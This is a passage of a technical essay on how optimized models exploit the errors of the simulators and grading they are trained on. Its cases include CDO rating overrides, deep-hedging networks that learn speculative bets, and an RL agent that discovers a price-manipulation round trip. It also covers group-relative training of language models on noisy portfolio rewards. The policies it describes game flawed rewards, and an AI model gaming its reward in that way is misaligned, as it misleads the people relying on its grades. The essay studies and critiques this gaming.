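The final ratings were much less closely tied to the model. On average, the model allowed 63.4% of a CDO to be AAA, and the agency gave AAA to 75.5%. The correlation between the two figures was only 0.49. In the fifth of deals where the model's figure was lowest, it allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if investors expect every deal to be about three-quarters AAA, the deals with the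 lowest model figures must get the largest additions.

An override can be justified if the committee knows something the model leaves out, such as insurance or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang checked these factors, along with extra collateral and access to emergency funds, and found they explained very little. Larger overrides also predicted more severe downgrades. After adjusting for deal type, year and other features, an extra 10 points of AAA raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about 21%. If the committees had added useful information, overrides should not have predicted worse results.

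The agency also applied a looser limit for AAA than the one it published. Before April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met only the published limit for AA. New deals then began to meet the AAA limit almost exactly, but the agency kept monitoring older deals under the looser one. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. The looser limit added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, less than the overrides did. They estimate that without the overrides or the looser limit, the AAA tranches as issued would have been rated BBB on average.

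### Housing and the limits of the evidence

By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's data were intact. The agency had cut 31.2% to CC, close to the bottom of the scale, and 3.9% to D, which means default. The share in default alone was almost 50 times Fitch's seven-year limit of 0.08%, even though most of the deals were much less than seven years old.

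These failures could have happened without any gaming if the models were wrong about housing. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call in which Fitch staff said their model assumed steadily rising house prices. The staff expected the model to break down completely if prices fell 1% to 2% for an extended period, with damage perhaps reaching AA or AAA tranches. Subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, had little default history, and many pools contained loans from the same regions and years.

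A shared housing market is especially dangerous for a CDO-squared. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, the 40 pools were independent, so the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared almost never failed. If one common factor drives all 40 pools equally, that tranche's default probability rises to about 1.5%, about 15 times the AAA limit, even if each bond's risk and the correlation within each pool stay the same.

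Comparing types of CDO helps separate the housing error from the overrides:

| Assets in the pool | Average override (points of AAA) | AAA ratings downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage-backed securities | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |

Downgrades by type of CDO suggest that housing, rather than overrides, was the main cause of the collapse. CDOs of corporate loans had the largest overrides but far fewer downgrades than mortgage CDOs, although Moody's was still reviewing loan CDOs in August 2009. The recession hurt companies too, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

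Following the model would not have protected the AAA tranches of many of the mortgage CDOs either. Without the 8.1-point override, the average AAA tranche would have been about 72% of the pool instead of 80%, leaving 28% to absorb losses first. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 had fallen from about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. Market prices in a crisis can exaggerate eventual losses, and the average mortgage CDO held better-rated securities than these, but a pool with many such securities could easily have lost more than 28%.

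Larger overrides predicted worse downgrades even among CDOs of corporate loans alone, so housing doesn't explain the whole pattern. Griffin and colleagues also found that S&P and Moody's each later made deeper downgrades to the pools it had considered riskier than the other agency did. The models' initial results therefore helped identify the worse deals, even though they greatly underestimated the overall risk.

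The evidence that arrangers sought out assets whose risk the model understated is weaker, because an honest modeling error would look almost the same. If mortgage securities failed more often than the model predicted, an arranger may have picked them for that reason, or the model may have been wrong about all mortgage securities. A clear test would compare the securities that arrangers bought with others that the model graded identically and that were available at the same time. Even that would not show whether the arrangers knew about the error or just wanted the highest yield. It is also hard to say how innocent the housing assumption was, because a stricter one would have meant fewer AAA tranches and lower fees for the agencies that rated them.

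## Hedging policies that learn the errors of their simulator

A neural network trained on simulated returns can exploit a model's errors, as a CDO arranger could. Training favors whatever scores well on the simulated paths, including trades that are profitable only because of those errors. Banks encountered this problem in deep hedging, where a network learns to offset the risk of a derivative (a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a stock).

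### How deep hedging works

A bank that sells a call option must pay the buyer the amount by which a stock ends above an agreed price. The bank can offset most of this risk by holding some of the stock and adjusting the holding as the price moves. The traditional method, delta hedging, takes the size of the holding from a formula that usually ignores trading costs. Deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and others introduced in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network:

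1. A simulator draws many paths for the prices of the stock and of anything else the bank can trade, such as other options.
2. At each step of a path, the network receives the state of the market and outputs a list of trades.
3. At the end of the path, the bank's profit is X = Z + G − C, where Z is the derivative's payoff (negative if the bank owes it), G is the gain from trading, and C is the cost of trading.
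4. Training adjusts the network to raise the certainty equivalent of X across all the paths.

A common choice of certainty equivalent comes from exponential utility:

CE(X) = −(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λX))

A higher λ gives more weight to losses. If X is normally distributed, this is the mean of X minus λ/2 times its variance.

### The bet inside the hedge

Because the mean of X counts towards the score, the network can raise its score by making money as well as by reducing risk. If a simulated instrument drifts upwards, buying it helps whether or not it offsets the derivative. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, show that with exponential utility and no trading costs, the best strategy splits exactly into two parts:

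trained strategy = clean hedge + best speculative strategy

The speculative part is what the network would do if the bank had sold no derivative at all.

Suppose a trading desk has sold a derivative whose value moves like $10 million of stocks, so the clean hedge is to hold $10 million of stocks for the year. The simulator has the 6-point excess return and 18-point standard deviation of the earlier examples. If the desk has $20 million of capital and a risk aversion of γ = 3, then λ is 3/20 per million dollars, and the best holding in millions is

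10 + 0.06 / (λ × 0.18²) = 10 + 12.3

More than half of the $22.3 million holding is a bet on the stock market rather than a hedge. The size of that bet depends on the mean, which is hard to estimate precisely from 30 years of data. If the simulator's mean is one standard error too high, the holding rises to $29.1 million, and if it is one standard error too low, the holding falls to $15.6 million. The clean hedge is $10 million in every case.

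In a companion paper with the same main title, Buehler and colleagues give examples from real markets. A network trained on the S&P 500 from 2015 to 2021 may learn that buying call options always makes money. Selling put options, which insure the buyer against a fall, also makes money on average. They think a trained network relies too much on the size and persistence of these patterns, though they don't regard the patterns as statistical mistakes.

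### Reweighting the paths

Subtracting the average return from a simulated stock is easy. Doing it for a whole set of options is much harder, because their prices depend on the stock and on one another, and a careless adjustment can create riskless profits. Buehler and colleagues instead keep every path and change how much each one counts:

1. Train a network with nothing to hedge (Z = 0). It learns the best purely speculative strategy after costs.
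2. Give each path a weight proportional to e^(−λ × profit), where the profit is what the speculative strategy earned on that path. Paths on which it made money count for less, and paths on which it lost money count for more.
3. Train the hedging network on the weighted paths.

Suppose a stock gains 10% on 600 of 1,000 paths and loses 10% on the other 400, and trading is free. The best speculative strategy is to buy the stock. At the best position size, each rising path has a weight of 0.83 and each falling path has a weight of 1.25. Both groups then have a total weight of 500, so the stock's weighted average return is zero.

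This works for any simulator because the first step ends when the bet has reached its best size. At that size, buying slightly more adds nothing to expected utility, so the average of return × marginal utility is zero. The weights are those marginal utilities, so the weighted average return is also zero. With trading costs, the reweighting only makes each instrument's expected return smaller than the cost of trading it.

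Many sets of weights would remove the speculative profit. With exponential utility, this method finds the set that changes the original probabilities least, as measured by relative entropy (the average of weight × ln weight). If returns are normally distributed, it shifts the means and leaves volatilities and correlations unchanged.

The simulator must not allow a strategy that never loses. If it did, the network in the first step would enlarge its position without limit, and reweighting the paths could not prevent this, because a strategy that profits on every path profits under any weights.

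### Two experiments on simulated options

In their first experiment, Buehler and colleagues simulated the EURO STOXX 50 index and its options with a simple statistical model that predicts each day's changes from the previous two days. They drew 100,000 paths of 30 days, with options at maturities of 20, 40 and 60 days, and set trading costs at 0.001. Before the reweighting, the average payoffs of many options differed from their prices by more than the cost of trading. Afterward, the differences were within that cost.

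They then trained a second speculative network on the reweighted paths, and its profits clustered tightly around zero. But they doubled the trading cost to 0.002 for this check, which made it less demanding because any leftover drift was harder to profit from.

In the second experiment, the simulator was a GAN and the bank had sold a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above a set level. One network learned to hedge the call on the original paths and another on the reweighted paths. Profits from the first hedge had wider tails. When Buehler and colleagues subtracted the speculative strategy from the first hedge, its profit distribution matched that of the second, as the formula for the split predicts.

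They also tested both hedges on markets altered by changing the path weights by a relative entropy of 0.05 and then 0.5. Even the smaller change made the original hedge's results much worse, while the clean hedge's results barely changed. They chart these results but don't give numbers for the losses.

They describe the smaller change as slight, but it is fairly large for a single instrument. If it only shifted the mean of a normally distributed return, a relative entropy of 0.05 would move that mean by 0.32 standard deviations. Over 40 trading days, that changes the annual Sharpe ratio by about 0.8. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from ten years of data is about 0.3. An error of 0.8 is more likely in a strategy that training has selected as the best combination of many instruments than in a single instrument. The changes also hurt the original strategy in particular.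 Changes chosen to hurt the clean hedge, such as a jump in volatility, would probably have hurt that hedge more.

### Whether a stricter risk measure is enough

An alternative is to keep the simulator's drift and penalize losses more heavily. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (2024), François, Gauthier and colleagues respond to Horikawa and Nakagawa's claim that deep hedging adds a speculative strategy to the ordinary hedge. They agree that this happens if the risk measure gives too little weight to bad outcomes, but find that a suitable measure prevents it.

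The choice of risk measure can determine whether a network gains by betting on the drift. With exponential utility, the benefit of a small bet is proportional to its size and the risk penalty to the square of its size, so some bet always improves the objective unless the drift is zero. A network can instead minimize its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. If the derivative is otherwise perfectly hedged and returns are normal, the benefit and the penalty are then both proportional to the size of the bet, so betting helps only if the expected return is more than 2.06 standard deviations. For stocks over one year, the expected return is about a third of a standard deviation.

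The protection weakens when the hedge leaves some unrelated risk behind, as real hedges do. Adding a small bet to an existing risk barely changes the worst 5% of outcomes but still raises the mean, so a small bet becomes worthwhile again. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) tested for speculation by measuring the risk of holding only the difference between its learned hedge and a formula-based one. The risk was positive in every case, which the paper interprets as no evidence of speculation. This test could miss a bet that is worthwhile only in combination with the hedge's leftover risk.

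### Errors other than drift

Removing the drift does not correct errors in volatility or in how often prices jump. Most recent work on deep hedging deals with these errors by training on more than one possible market.

Schmid and Oeltz (2025), in *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach*, train one network on paths from several option-pricing models. The network also takes as input a short list of numbers describing the kind of market, so a bank can adapt the hedge to new conditions by re-estimating those numbers instead of retraining the network. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) sets the drift to zero and treats volatility as unknown. It tests the resulting hedges on S&P 100 stocks over windows of 128 trading days. The windows overlap, so there are far fewer independent tests than windows.

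Other methods train against the worst market within some distance of the simulator. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) reports that this improved results on unfamiliar simulated markets and on real data, but that performance depended on the distance chosen. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) separately limits how far the path weights can change and how far the paths can move. It selects both limits by validation, so they still depend on a limited history.

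*Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) separates training from grading. Several methods, including deep hedging, supply candidate policies, and a second stage calculates what each would cost under unfavourable path weights. Because a policy that hardly hedges can rank first on cost alone, the ranking also limits how much risk a policy may leave unhedged.

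### How much optimization inflates a grade

The same problem arises whenever someone optimizes a portfolio on a simulator and then grades it on that same simulator. The average size of the error has a simple formula if the simulator's volatilities and correlations are exactly right and only its means are estimated, from n years of data.

Start with one risky asset and cash. The asset's true mean excess return is μ, its estimated mean is m, and its variance is σ². An investor with risk aversion γ who trusts the simulator puts a share w = m/(γσ²) in the asset. The simulator overstates the certainty equivalent of this portfolio by

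w × (m − μ) = m × (m − μ) / (γσ²)

The estimate m has mean μ and variance σ²/n, so m × (m − μ) averages σ²/n and the overstatement averages 1/(γn).

With k assets, the investor can rearrange them into k uncorrelated combinations and apply the same reasoning to each. The overstatements add up:

average overstatement = k/(γn) a year

For γ = 3 and n = 30, that is 1.1 percentage points for one asset and 55.6 points for fifty.

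This bias arises because the investor buys more of any asset whose return the simulator overestimates, so a portfolio fixed in advance doesn't have it. The fixed portfolio's error is also w × (m − μ), but w no longer depends on m, so overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and the average error is zero. The error on any one occasion can still be large, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points for an all-stock portfolio.

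Half of the overstatement comes from an inflated grade and half from a worse portfolio. In the table, the single asset is the stock market from the earlier examples, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. The best combination of the fifty assets has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

| Certainty equivalent above cash, per year | One asset | Fifty assets |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible portfolio | 1.9% | 16.7% |
| Optimized portfolio, average grade on the simulator | 2.4% | 44.4% |
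| Optimized portfolio, average true value | 1.3% | −11.1% |

With fifty assets, the simulator gives a spectacular grade to a portfolio that leaves the investor worse off than holding cash.

The formula assumes that the investor can borrow and sell short freely. Trading costs and position limits reduce the overstatement. Estimating the correlations as well as the means would increase it, as the example of the two similar stocks and the faulty generator suggests. Near-identical assets count in full, because a small error in the gap between their means makes a large long-short position look worthwhile.

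A trained policy can have a large k even with few assets. If it can adjust its position in each of ten stocks according to five market signals, it makes about fifty separate choices, each depending on an estimated mean.

Testing the policy on fresh paths from the same simulator doesn't reveal the problem, because those paths have the same wrong means. Fitting the training simulator to half of the years and the grading simulator to the other half would help. If returns are independent from year to year, the two simulators' errors are also independent, and the average overstatement disappears. However, the policy would be worse, because the training simulator would be fitted to only half the data.

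### A limit on the error in expected utility

The average overstatement doesn't measure how large the error could be in the worst case. One way to bound that error is to use the total variation distance between the simulator and the market, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, the simulator's error in expected utility can't exceed this distance, however well a policy exploits the simulator.

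In the stock example, if a simulator's mean is one standard error too high, its distance from the true market is about 0.07 over one year and 0.38 over 30 independent years. A simulator that is accurate enough to grade a one-year decision may therefore be far too inaccurate to grade a lifetime plan.

Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound of this kind for a specific simulator, which builds the joint distribution of d assets from relationships between pairs. For every policy that satisfies their conditions,

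error in expected utility ≤ K × (ζ + c × ε^(1/(2d − 1)))

ζ covers errors in the distributions of the individual assets and in the structure of the model, and ε is the largest error in the parameters that describe how pairs of assets move together. K grows with the investment horizon, and c depends on the number of assets. Their utility measure also penalizes the risk of large losses in each period.

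The policy that scores highest on the simulator can have a true expected utility that falls short of the best available by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overstate the chosen policy's utility by the full bound and understate the best policy's by the same amount. Gelissen and Yuan add two more terms, one for the finite number of simulated paths and one for training that stops short of the best policy, but leave measuring them for later work.

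The bound shows that a policy's shortfall goes to zero as the simulator and the training improve, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular simulator is good enough. With seven assets, as in the paper's study, c is at least 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, and the exponent on the parameter error ε is 1/13. Cutting ε by 99% would therefore lower its term by only 30%.

Gelissen and Yuan also trained policies to divide money among US stock indices, Chinese stock funds and gold. The average of ten policies had a Sharpe ratio of 2.31 over 22 months, higher than six other methods. However, a Sharpe ratio measured over such a short period has a standard error of about 0.7. Adding simulated paths to the historical training data reduced trading by 41.5% and left growth about the same.

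### Profiting from a price-impact rule

The simulators described so far produce the same prices whatever the policy does. Real trades, especially large ones, move prices, and Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* that a simulation without this effect can overstate performance. But if a simulator includes a rule for price impact, the policy can learn to exploit that rule too.

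Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a simulator in which a trade of size v permanently moves the price by

θ × v^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. The trader also pays a temporary cost that rises with the size of the trade. Because of the exponent of 0.1, a trade twenty times as large moves the price by only 1.35 times as much. Buying one share in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20θ, and selling all 20 at once lowers it by only 1.35θ. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at the higher price. If the impact were proportional to the size of the trade, with the same θ and the same temporary cost, every such round trip would lose money on average.

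An agent was trained on 500 simulated trading sessions of 21 steps. At each step it received only the time, the price and its current holding, and it had to end each session with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last. A comparison method was given the form of the simulator's equations but had to estimate the impact parameters from simulated orders. The table gives average profits over 1,000 new sessions, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

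| Volatility | Agent, 500 sessions | Estimated parameters, 500 orders | Estimated parameters, 5,000 orders | Parameters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

The agent's profit was statistically significant at the two lower volatilities. No method made a significant profit at the highest volatility, which is the realistic one, based on Microsoft's shares. The simulator still isn't safe at that level, because the expected profit of a given strategy doesn't depend on volatility, so with enough simulated sessions the profit would be significant there too.

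It is less clear that the agent found the strategy by learning how its trades moved the price. The reward formula credits the agent with the price of each share it buys, although buying costs money, so the formula encourages buying at every step. The agent must finish with no shares, which forces the final sale. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this simulator. The experiment shows that a trained policy can end up with a strategy that profits from the impact rule, but the reward formula may be part of the reason.

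The strategy may also work in some real markets, since studies of individual trades find that impact grows more slowly than trade size. Tsaknaki and colleagues treat the strategy mainly as a risk of market manipulation. Either way, it is a problem for grading portfolios, because the simulator would give high grades to strategies that are illegal or unprofitable in practice.

Reweighting the paths wouldn't fix this, because the profit comes from how the simulated price responds to the policy's own trades. The first step of drift removal is still a useful check. Before using the simulator for anything else, a builder can train a policy with nothing to hedge, require it to finish with no holdings, and look at how it makes money.

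### Removing genuine forecasts

Reweighting removes real drifts along with the simulator's errors. Investors have good reasons to expect stocks to beat cash over long periods, and sellers of put options earn a premium for taking on the risk of a crash.

This is usually acceptable for a hedging desk, whose job is to offset the risk of what the bank has sold. The bank can assign speculation to another desk with its own limits. Buehler and colleagues liken their approach to managing a stock portfolio with a standard risk model, which estimates how stocks move together but does not forecast their returns. But because put options appear fairly priced on the reweighted paths, to within trading costs, the network may hedge with them even when they are expensive and a cheaper hedge in the stock would do nearly as well.

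Removing the drift is unsuitable for deciding how to divide savings among stocks, bonds and cash, because it gives every asset the same expected return as cash. The best portfolio is then all cash, and with γ = 3 an all-stock portfolio gets a grade 4.9 points lower. In the retirement study, the best portfolio for every couple would have been all bills.

Researchers disagree about how much real information drift removal would discard beyond the general return on stocks. Zhu and Cai cite one project that reproduced almost all of 319 published predictors of stock returns, and another in which most of 452 predictors failed. In their review of research up to August 2026, they find no general AI method that reliably beats the market after costs and adjustment for risk.

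An allocator can keep part of the drift by multiplying every estimated mean by the same factor. In the setting of the k/(γn) formula, the factor that gives the best average result is

S² / (S² + k/n)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the best combination of assets. In the one-asset example the factor is 0.77, and the average true certainty equivalent is 1.4%, compared with 1.3% when the investor uses the estimated mean in full and zero when the investor removes it. With fifty assets the factor is 0.375, and the result is 6.3%, compared with −11.1% and zero. Removing the drift entirely is therefore better than trusting it when there are many assets and little data, but worse when there is one asset with a long record. The difficulty is that S is unknown, and the simulator overstates it for the same reason that it overstates the grade.

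Training against the worst nearby market has a similar effect. If the simulator's mean for stocks is 6 points, guarding against an error of one standard error lowers the mean used in training to 2.7 points, and the best share in stocks falls from 62% to 28%. Guarding against two standard errors reduces that share to zero. A limit that a hedging desk would consider prudent could therefore keep a long-term saver out of the stock market.

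## Training a portfolio model on simulated rewards

A bank can remove the average returns from a hedging simulator, but a model that divides savings among stocks, bonds and cash needs those averages. In *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, Bendatu and Lu (2026) trained a portfolio model on simulated next-day returns, and it did better on later real returns than a similar model trained on history alone. Their model is a conventional neural network. Language models trained to choose investments have mostly learned from realized returns. Both types of model are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

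### Scoring several answers to the same prompt

Ouyang and Lee (2026), in *FinATOM*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to divide a portfolio among five ETFs that hold gold, US stocks, long-term government bonds, US dollars and energy stocks. The model reads the last 20 days of returns, some risk statistics and a summary of economic news, and then writes five weights. It first learned to imitate a mean-variance formula that uses the same 20 days. It then went through group-relative training:

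1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
2. Software scores each portfolio by its Sharpe ratio over the next 21 trading days, minus a penalty for departing from the formula's portfolio.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

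In tests from 2023 to October 2025, the group-relative stage raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.43 to 1.53. An equal-weight portfolio scored 1.25, and the formula the model had imitated scored 1.54. The improvement came entirely from 2024 and 2025, and Ouyang and Lee ran the training only once for each test period. Even if the portfolios' returns before and after this stage had a correlation of 0.99, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.08.

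*FinRankGRPO* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of training to teach a language model to rank 15 ETFs by their returns over the coming week. Across 314 test weeks, the average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones was 0.018. Random rankings would give an average of zero with a standard error of 0.015, so the result is weak evidence of skill. The resulting portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for equal weights.

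Some researchers also grade the reasoning. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, trained a language model to select trading signals and rewarded it with the portfolio's excess return over the market during the next five days. A second language model checks the answer for contradictions and invented facts, and can deduct up to 100% of the size of that excess return. A full deduction reduces a positive excess return to zero and doubles a negative one. A badly reasoned answer that beat the market therefore still scores higher than a well-reasoned one that trailed it.

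Sun and colleagues check whether a model's evidence, reasoning and decision support one another. This makes it harder for the model to invent its reasons, but a well-supported decision can still lose money.

### Why sharing a market path doesn't cancel luck

All the answers to one prompt face the same market returns, so the comparison may seem to remove the market's luck. Suppose one answer puts 30% of the portfolio in stocks and another puts 80% in stocks, with the rest in cash. If stocks beat cash by r, the returns of the two portfolios differ by

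0.8r − 0.3r = 0.5r

The sign of r decides which answer gets the higher reward, whatever reasons the model gave. In the running example, stocks beat cash by an average of 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 18 points, but they trail cash in about 46% of 21-day periods. After each of those periods, training pushes the model towards the more cautious answer.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates another problem. If the score is simply the return over cash, an answer with a stock share of w has the advantage

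sign of r × (w − average w) / standard deviation of w

The size of r has disappeared, so a month in which stocks gain 0.1% has the same effect as one in which they gain 10%. Over many months, the model learns how often an asset beats cash rather than by how much. For example, a strategy might gain 1% in eleven months of the year and lose 15% in the twelfth. It loses about 4% a year, but answers that put more money in it win eleven of the twelve comparisons. Training on more months wouldn't correct this error.

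Ouyang and Lee reduce the problem by never dividing by less than 0.65, which keeps some information about the size of the differences when the scores are close. Their score is also a Sharpe ratio, so the arithmetic isn't identical, but the ranking of the eight answers still depends on which funds did well in those 21 days. The penalty for departing from the formula limits how far one lucky month can move the model. *AllocFlow* (2026), a trading system that doesn't generate its portfolios with a language model, has the same weakness because it compares eight portfolios on the next 24 hourly price bars.

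### The luck share

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied how luck affects group-relative training for agents that use software tools, not for investors. A small language model handled customer requests in a simulated office where the tools sometimes failed at random. Sakib defines the luck share of the reward, for a given prompt, as

luck share = variance explained by the random events / total variance

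Before training, the luck share was 33% to 38%. Sakib then gave all eight answers to a prompt the same schedule of tool failures, a technique called common random numbers. This removes the luck share from the variance of the difference between two answers. Sakib warns that the remaining variance isn't pure skill, because part of it depends on both the failures and the agent's choices. For example, the same failure can ruin one approach and barely affect another.

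Portfolio answers scored on the same realized returns already share their random events. Suppose a model puts either 30% or 80% in stocks, with equal probability. In the running example, 81% of the variance in its annual return over cash is luck common to both choices, and comparing answers on the same path removes it. But 90% of the remaining variance is still luck, because unpredictable stock returns affect the two allocations differently. Over 21 days, luck makes up 99% of the remaining variance.

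The training results were mixed even with tools. When Sakib trained with tool failures, the final success rate was 66.8% with shared schedules and 61.8% with independent ones. The main measure, fixed in advance, was average success throughout training. Shared schedules improved it by 3.7 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 7.8, and one of the three pairs of runs showed no gain. When the random errors were in the grading instead of the tools, the improvement was only 0.3 points.

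Sharing the events can also remove useful comparisons. In more than half of the groups with shared failures, all eight answers got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. With independent failures, this happened in about 13% of groups. Sakib also constructs an example in which sharing reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the training update.

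### Lessons that outlast a bad result

An agent can also learn from luck through notes it writes for itself, without any change to the model. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a lesson about one unlucky failure led models to choose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The lesson had this effect only when it came with a report that the last run had failed. When models read the same lesson after a report of success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool also had almost no effect.

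Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One asked the model whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, which lowered the error rate to 7.5%. The other used the same instructions after both successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither made much difference for Mistral Large 4.

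The models in this experiment had a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, enough to make it clear which tool was better. An investor seldom has such a clear record, so a note about a trading loss could be more misleading, although the experiment didn't test this. An agent could store a simulated grade with each decision instead of the decision's return, but its notes would then carry the simulator's errors forward.

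### Replacing the sign with the simulator's mean

Averaging each answer's return over a set of scenarios changes the difference in return between 80% and 30% in stocks from 0.5r to 0.5m, where r is the excess return of stocks in one market outcome and m is their average excess return in the scenarios. The sign of m, rather than of a single market outcome, then decides which answer wins, and m can be the same for thousands of prompts.

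Common random numbers are more useful here because they reduce the error from drawing a finite number of paths. Suppose two answers hold 50% and 55% in stocks, and their true average returns differ by 0.3 points a year. If software scores each answer on its own set of 1,000 one-year paths, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.42 points. If it scores both on the same 1,000 paths, the standard error is 0.03 points.

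Neither method corrects errors in the simulator's mean, and these matter more once the score penalizes risk. With γ = 3, the answer with 80% in stocks scores higher than the one with 30% only if the mean m is above about 5.3 points. The true mean is 6, so the 80% answer is slightly better. A simulator fitted to 30 years of returns has a 42% chance of a mean below 5.3, which would make the 30% answer score higher in every comparison. Grading on a single year of realized returns favors the wrong answer 49% of the time, but the favored answer changes from year to year.

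### How scenario-context rollout makes its scenarios

Bendatu and Lu's simulator doesn't use the same distribution every day. It generates next-day returns that depend on economic conditions:

1. It summarizes each day using market returns, economic indicators such as oil prices and policy uncertainty, and policy texts.
2. It flags unusual days and groups similar ones together. In one group, geopolitical tension and oil prices rise, shares in healthcare and consumer staples do well, and financial shares do badly.
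3. For the current day, it finds the past days with the most similar conditions.
4. A statistical model converts the conditions on each of those past days into a set of next-day returns for all the assets, using only information available at the time. The simulator draws its scenarios at random from these sets.

The scenarios are estimates of how assets respond to economic conditions, not realized returns. If the statistical model leaves out movements that those conditions don't explain, the scenarios will be less volatile than real markets.

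The reward for a portfolio is its average return over the scenarios, minus penalties for severe losses and trading. When economic stress is high, the software multiplies the scenario returns by a number below 1. Bendatu and Lu intend this to discourage risk-taking, but the effect depends on the form of the risk penalty. With a penalty proportional to variance, halving all the returns halves the expected gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the best position is twice as large.

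### A simulated reward followed by a real next day

Today's portfolio affects later decisions, for example through the cost of changing it. Many reinforcement learning methods handle this with a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. Here the state includes market data and the portfolio's recent history. Training moves the critic's estimate for today towards

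target = today's reward + δ × critic's estimate for tomorrow's state

where δ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The simulator can supply many possible returns for today's reward, but the historical record contains only one next day. Suppose the simulated returns average a 3% loss on a day when the market actually rose 1%. The critic's training target then combines a reward based on the loss with the estimated value of a state that followed the gain. The critic learns a value that is wrong for both the simulator and the real market, and drawing more scenarios doesn't help.

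Bendatu and Lu derive a limit on the resulting error in the critic:

error ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × L × D

D is the largest distance between the real and simulated return distributions, and L measures how strongly the critic's estimate depends on the latest return. With δ = 0.99, the first factor is 99, so a small daily mismatch can produce a large error in the estimate of all future rewards. The error is zero if the next state doesn't depend on today's return.

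Their repair is to create a simulated next state by updating today's state with the average scenario return. The target then uses a mixture:

(1 − β) × value of the real next state + β × value of the simulated next state

Setting β to 1 would remove the real next state altogether, but the simulated one has its own error because an average day is calmer than the scenarios behind it. If half the scenarios show a 3% gain and half show a 3% loss, the simulated next state records no change at all. In a simplified analysis, the limit on the error is lowest when

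β = A / (A + B)

where A is the squared distance between the real and simulated distributions and B is the variance of the scenarios.

A more direct fix would be to update the state separately for each scenario and average the critic's estimates for the resulting states. This would match every simulated reward with its own next state, but the critic would have to run once per scenario. Bendatu and Lu don't compare their method with this one.

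### Results from 2020 to 2023

Bendatu and Lu trained on US data from 2009 to 2017, validated on data from 2018 and 2019, and tested on real returns from 2020 to 2023. They built 31 lists of roughly 10 to 20 assets. The table gives median Sharpe ratios for their method, equal weights, and two other policies trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, one on realized returns and the other on rewards based on resampled recent returns.

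| Assets | Equal weights | Realized returns | Resampled returns | Scenario-context rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volatility stocks (10 lists) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Low-volatility stocks (10 lists) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Other stocks (10 lists) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| ETFs (1 list) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The largest falls in value were also much smaller. For the ETFs, the largest was 18% with scenario-context rollout and 37% with equal weights.

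The ETF policy must have held better assets or changed its holdings at better times, because lower risk alone doesn't explain these gains. Its annual volatility was 17.5%, compared with 22.5% for equal weights. An equal-weight investor could have matched that volatility by keeping about 22% in cash, but the Sharpe ratio would have stayed at 0.51 and the largest fall would have been about 29%.

The 31 lists provide much less evidence than 31 independent tests because they all cover the same four years, which included major falls in 2020 and 2022. If the ETF policy's returns had a correlation of 0.8 with those of equal weights, the 0.5 difference between their Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of about 0.3.

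The price data for the high-volatility stocks also look wrong. The upper quartile of annual volatility for the equal-weighted portfolios is 305%, yet their largest falls are mostly below 50%. This combination is very unlikely in a diversified portfolio of US stocks, but errors that made some prices jump upwards could produce it.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Bendatu and Lu added them one at a time:

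| Version | Median Sharpe ratio | Median largest fall |
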